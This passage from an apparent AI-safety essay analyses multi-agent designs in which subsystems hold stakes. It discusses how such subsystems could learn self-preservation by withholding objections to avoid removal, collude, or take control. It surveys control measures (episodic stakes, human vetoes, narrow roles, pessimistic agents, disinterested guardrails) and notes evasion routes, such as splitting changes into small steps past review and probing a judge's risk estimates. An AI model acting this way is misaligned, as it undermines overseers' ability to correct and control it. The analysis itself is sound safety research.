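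Ågren and Clark quote the biologist Richard Dawkins's advice that we can talk about genes as if they had aims, provided we could translate the claim back into respectable terms. By that rule, "the evaluator wants to survive" would mean that prompts like this one tend to stay in the population. That translation is enough to describe most of what happened in Economy of Minds.

Training on a subsystem's own reward can go further, because it adjusts the subsystem's behaviour directly. Suppose a subsystem gets a reward of 1 at every step until it is removed. With a discount of 0.6, as on Humphrys's robot, all later rewards are worth 1.5 in total. With a discount of 0.99, they are worth 99. If some actions make removal less likely, and removals happen often enough during training, the subsystem will learn to take those actions without needing any concept of removal, even if they make it considerably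 worse at its current task.

A subsystem that can plan might avoid removal without such training. It would have to know that it could be removed, have some influence over whether this happens, and care about something beyond the current task, but it wouldn't have to value its own existence. Suppose an environmentalist subsystem can save 10 hectares of wetland by blocking a road, but doing so brings a 50% chance of bankruptcy and removal. If it stays, it expects to save 2 hectares in each of 20 later decisions, or 40 in total. Blocking the road therefore saves 10 hectares now but loses an average of 20 later, so a stake meant to sustain the subsystem's objections gives it a reason to withhold this one.

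A designer could test for this kind of planning by telling the subsystems that, from the next task on, the system will remove any subsystem that blocks a road. Selection can't affect behaviour until some subsystems have been removed, so an immediate drop in objections would need another explanation. The subsystem may be planning to avoid removal, but a language model might also treat the warning as an instruction not to block roads. To distinguish these explanations, the designer could tell the environmentalist that blocking a road will lead to the removal of an unrelated subsystem instead. If it stops objecting only when its own place is at risk, self-preservation becomes the more likely explanation.

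## Limiting the stakes, and what each limit gives up

An environmentalist subsystem that lets one road through so that it can stay in the system and protect more wetland later is acting sensibly, given its reward. But it has also stopped objecting, which was the reason for giving it a stake. Cases like this suggest a dilemma:

1. Subsystems can keep up a real contest over values only if they have lasting interests and the leverage to act on them.
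2. Anything with lasting interests and leverage has a reason to collude, take control or protect itself.
3. So the contest is safe only to the extent that it is weak.

The four tests for a stake imply that a contest needs lasting interests and leverage, but it is less certain that these bring danger. Even if they do, the danger might grow more slowly than the strength of the contest, or depend on something a designer can change separately.

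### Does danger grow with the stake?

The environmentalist's stake has a size, which is its reward per hectare, and a length, which is the number of later decisions it plans for. Blocking the road gains it 10 hectares, but the risk of removal loses it an average of 1 hectare for each later decision, so it objects only if it plans for fewer than 10 of them. Doubling its reward per hectare doubles both the gain and the loss, so its choice stays the same. Cutting the number of later decisions it plans for from 20 to 5 makes it object.

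A larger reward carries a risk, because under W-learning it gives a subsystem more power over the others. But in this example, the subsystem's motive to hold back depends on how far ahead it plans, not on the size of its reward.

Stakes can also grow without adding a reason to collude. If Alice's and Bob's rewards in the debate training had added up to 100 instead of 1, each would have had far more to lose, but no deal could have raised both rewards.

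*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world). Removing any one should prevent most of the danger. A stake gives a subsystem something like a goal, and leverage is a kind of affordance. On this view, a designer could give a subsystem a large stake if it could act on that stake only in a very limited way, such as by blocking roads through wetlands. However, all three properties come in degrees, and a subsystem that can block roads can also use that veto to bargain.

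So danger doesn't have to rise at the same rate as the stake, but every known way of separating them has a cost:

| Limit | Most useful against | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes end with each task | Long-term scheming | Effects appear quickly | No saving or trading between tasks |
| An outside funder pays only for results | Subsystems enriching one another | Results are easy to measure | Values nobody pays for disappear |
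| Different models | Coordination | Several capable models exist | Expense, and overlapping training data |
| People hold the veto | Irreversible mistakes | Decisions are few and slow | Delay |
| Narrow roles | One part taking control | The work divides cleanly | Less general ability |
| Planning for the worst case | Unprecedented disasters | A trusted person can help | Bias towards the status quo |
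| A judge with no stake | Judges that favour one side | People agree on what counts as harm | The judge represents nobody |

### Stakes that end with the task

The simplest way to stop a subsystem from scheming about the future is to give it nothing to gain there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent designed this way, BoMAI, which first appeared in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). BoMAI works in episodes and chooses each action only to increase its reward in the current one. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends before the operator leaves. Any power BoMAI gained over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase that episode's reward.

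BoMAI has to learn this. It builds its own model of where its reward comes from, and it might conclude that the reward is whatever number the computer has stored, not the number the operator gave. Controlling the computer's memory would then look useful. The safety argument relies on the model becoming accurate with experience, so it is stronger for BoMAI's later behaviour than for its early behaviour.

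Even though a subsystem whose stake ends with the task never plans beyond it, a loss can still have a lasting effect, because training can change the subsystem's weights after a bad result. Short stakes also make collusion harder, since a partner can't promise a favor in a later round.

But they also rule out honest promises. The trade between Lloyd's wetland and bus theories worked only because each could count on the other's budget in a different year. If each subsystem's stake ended with the year, the bus subsystem would get nothing for its concession, and neither would gain from trading. A minority that can't save its influence for the decisions that matter most to it will lose many of them.

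Slow effects are another difficulty. If a road takes five years to drain a wetland and the task ends when the panel approves the plan, the environmentalist's reward must depend on a forecast. Whichever component makes the forecast can then raise or lower that reward.

Designers can also break up long relationships without shortening the tasks. Idowu and colleagues suggest regularly changing agents' partners and model versions, as some regulators rotate their staff to keep them from adopting the assumptions of the industry they oversee. They suggest rotating the overseers too. But a verifier that has learned one proposer's tricks may then have to start again with another.

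### Paying only for results

An external funder who pays only for results sets the system's purpose from outside. If the currency is conserved, subsystems can't increase their combined wealth by paying one another, but they can still deceive the funder.

Funders can make deception harder by waiting to pay until they can see what a plan has done. But a subsystem that pays rent of 1 unit per round and gets its income 30 rounds later needs savings of about 30 units to survive, which favours subsystems that are already rich. Funders who pay quickly avoid this problem but reward whatever looks good at the time.

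What the currency can buy also matters. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss markets where AI agents trade for different people and companies. They suggest that giving agents a separate currency, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money, could partly protect the human economy from crashes in the agents' markets. A designer could apply the same idea within one system by making its currency good only for turns and computing time. A subsystem that accumulated a lot of this currency could then dominate the auctions but couldn't rent servers elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues note that a completely sealed economy would be useless, so some exchange with the outside has to remain, and it needs guarding.

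Even a funder that nobody deceives doesn't protect a value it leaves out, which is how the environmentalist went broke in the road-planning economy.

### Different models

Using different models instead of copies makes it harder for subsystems to predict one another. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and others (2025), who found that language models colluded less when there were more agents and the algorithms were more varied. Mixing models made no such difference in the Cournot study, so variety probably helps only in some settings.

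Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same text. Training on deliberately different data could help, but it costs more, and a checker trained on a narrow selection may be too weak to follow the work it checks. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires a guard AI to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Few models will meet that condition when the guarded AI is among the most capable, and those few may be quite similar.

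### Vetoes held by people

A person with a veto, such as a resident who depends on the wetland, already has a motive to use it, so a designer doesn't need to supply one. The system also can't retrain the resident for objecting. Human vetoes work well for decisions like approving a road, where a week's delay does little harm and a mistake could last for decades.

Human checks work badly when a system makes many decisions quickly. Tomašev and colleagues expect that real-time human oversight of agent markets will often be impossible, because the agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market fell suddenly and severely, probably because of automated trading.

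Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and sends one in a thousand to a person, who spends five minutes on each. That is about 83 hours of work a day, enough for more than ten full-time reviewers. The other 999,000 decisions go ahead without review, so the component that chooses which decisions to send has a lot of power. A subsystem might also get a large change past that component by splitting it into small steps, none of which looks important enough to send.

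Idowu and colleagues recommend a switch that lets people freeze the whole system or suspend particular agents when a monitor raises a serious alarm. The switch needs far less attention than reviewing individual decisions, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem and stopping is safe.

### Narrow roles

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler divides a large project among several kinds of system. Some AI systems compete to write and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Separate systems check spending, progress and compliance with the law, and report to people, who can change the plan during the work.

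This gives each subsystem a reason to do its own job well without putting any of them in charge of the project, since none of them can both choose the plan and spend the money.

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for similar limits on what each agent can see, do and spend. For example, a company's assistant shouldn't give one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once, because an instruction hidden in a web page could make that agent leak the data. Hyland and colleagues warn that without such limits, a system of many agents can turn into a single dominant agent with helpers. They also suggest limiting the component that assigns the work, either by giving it a narrow job or by having several such components check one another.

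They accept that a system like this will have less general ability for the same computing power, and that its parts could still collude or capture their overseers. Such a system also seems less suited to work that depends on one long chain of reasoning, which is hard to divide among specialists.

In Drexler's design, people settle conflicts over values when they choose a plan. The environmentalist could warn them about the wetland, but couldn't hold up a plan they wanted. This works well if the people choosing represent everyone affected. Drexler acknowledges that well-behaved AI wouldn't be enough for safety, because its users might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.

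### Planning for the worst case

The best counterexample to the dilemma is probably an agent that has both a reward and wide freedom to act. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It considers only the most probable models of the world, taking just enough of them to cover a fixed share, β, of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

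Suppose the agent has three models of a valley:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Reward for building a new road | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward for repairing the old road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new road has the higher average reward, at about 0.89. If β is 95%, the agent considers only models 1 and 2, where the worst result of building is 0.8, so it builds the new road. If β is 99%, it also considers model 3, where building yields nothing, and it repairs the old road.

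An agent like this would learn little by itself, so it asks a mentor to choose an action when the mentor might do much better or when every plan could lead to no reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks falls towards zero.

Their safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened. One of the models the agent considers possible matches the real world until *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever after. If the agent gives this model an initial probability of *k*, the chance that it never causes *E* for the first time is at least

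1 − (1 − β) / *k*

If *k* is 0.001, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, but a β of 99.999% guarantees at least a 99% chance. Designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it, but they do have to assume that recognising it isn't too complex a task for the agent's models.

An unprecedented internal takeover would be an event of this kind. The agent has a lasting interest in its reward and can act on it, but with high probability it would gain nothing from such a takeover. An agent can therefore have lasting interests and leverage without being dangerous in this way.

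The agent avoids anything new, including good things. It could drain a wetland, because people have done that many times, but it would not try a new way of restoring one unless the mentor did so first. A value that needs change would do badly under such an agent. Cohen and Hutter also have no practical algorithm for a powerful version, since the agent has to keep track of an enormous number of models.

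*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the idea to a system that seeks reward while staying close to the behaviour of a trusted person. If its guide is an ordinary imitation of that person, the system avoids an action only when it is certain that the person would never take it. A pessimistic imitation makes the system avoid any action the person might never take, and allows it to refuse to act and ask for help.

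By an earlier theorem, the cubes of the chances of asking at each step add up to a finite total. Requests therefore become rarer, though they might never stop. For example, a chance of 1/√*t* at step *t* fits the theorem and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

### A judge with no stake

A designer can remove a veto holder's stake instead of limiting it. Idowu and colleagues suggest overseers that "have no stake in the primary reward", so they gain nothing when the agents they watch do well. They also recommend that the team training agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. But training an overseer to find collusion may still mean rewarding it for what it finds, which can lead to false alarms.

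In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events without trying to bring any of them about. It can serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Like the fixed spam filter, it can block things without having a stake in the outcome, but it can also assess situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

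Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training could produce such a predictor. It would rest on two main rules:

- Text from people counts as evidence of what they said, not as fact. The sentence "This wetland is worthless" becomes "The developer wrote that this wetland is worthless", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether factual claims are true. This should teach it to explain people instead of imitating them.
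- The effects of the predictor's own answers never guide its training. Developers can't reward a version, or choose it over another, because its forecasts led to results they liked.

The guardrail then asks the predictor for the chance *p* of a specified harm if the action goes ahead, and the chance *q* if it doesn't. It blocks the action if

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) ≥ α

where people set the threshold α. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% gives a difference of 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 51% gives only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first increase and allow the second. A wetland that already has an even chance of disappearing would therefore get little protection from small additional threats.

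Small risks can also add up. Ten actions that each raised the left-hand side by 0.4 would all pass, but together they could raise the risk from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues say developers need to check the risk of the whole series separately.

An earlier experiment had a similar problem. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, simulated a gambling machine with ten levers that exploded if a reward was too large. The agent could pull up to 25 levers per game. When the guardrail blocked only actions with more than a 10% chance of an explosion, explosions were common even if the guardrail had the true odds, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

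The same paper compares an uncertain guardrail to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is right. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right about a danger, so Bengio and colleagues let the guardrail follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. In effect, every plausible theory has a veto, which can cause deadlock. When the guardrail in the experiment counted a wide range of theories as plausible, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When it counted only the most likely theories, explosions were frequent.

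### How safe is the judge?

Training without a stake doesn't guarantee that the predictor has no aims, since training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper proves a limit on this risk:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest dangerous share, before training, of any group of predictors that fit the training data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

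Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would usually need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important moments with each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes may be far from independent, because one false belief about what harms people could produce thousands of them.

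Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly yet. The paper sets out what rewriting the training text must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. Its guarantee also covers only one predictor, so we don't know whether it would hold for several that interact.

Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio presented a version of this as an advantage, because he now believes developers can build a capable agent from the predictor without losing the safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI alongside independent verification and other controls, which seems wise while so much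 of the case for it rests on untested assumptions.

### Why a judge can't replace a party

Even a perfect predictor couldn't do the environmentalist's job. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, says that scientific theories describe what is, not what ought to be, and applies this principle to its design. The predictor could estimate how many herons would leave if a road crossed the wetland and how many residents would be upset, but it couldn't decide how much the herons should count against a shorter commute.

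Somebody therefore has to specify which outcomes the guardrail should treat as harmful. Bengio and colleagues call this a "normative decision" for people to make, and don't try to settle it. When people disagree about a value, the training text can record who said what. Even if moral claims can be true or false, Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor would find out which are true.

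The guardrail isn't neutral between the parties either, because it compares every action with doing nothing. Suppose a road would destroy a wetland but let ambulances reach a village 40 minutes sooner. The guardrail can block the road to save the wetland, but it can't require the road to be built to save villagers, because their deaths would happen if nothing were done. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding action is the cautious choice, and say that cases where inaction is itself risky need separate analysis.

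Giving a subsystem a stake also gives it a reason to look for problems nobody asked about. The guardrail answers only the questions put to it, but a subsystem that loses reward for every hectare of wetland destroyed might find that a gravel pit for the road would drain a second wetland. It can also bargain. Judges with no interest in a case likewise depend on the two sides to find evidence and propose settlements.

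A designer could use both, letting subsystems with stakes argue over the road while a judge with no stake blocks a short list of actions that people on every side oppose, such as changing the accounts or disabling another subsystem's veto. The judge would gain nothing by favouring a side, and its lack of values would matter less because the list wouldn't settle any dispute about values. The subsystems would still have a reason to look for loopholes in the judge's risk estimates, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem. The list would also have to stay short, because if somebody added "building on wetlands" to it, the environmentalist would win every dispute about wetlands without arguing.
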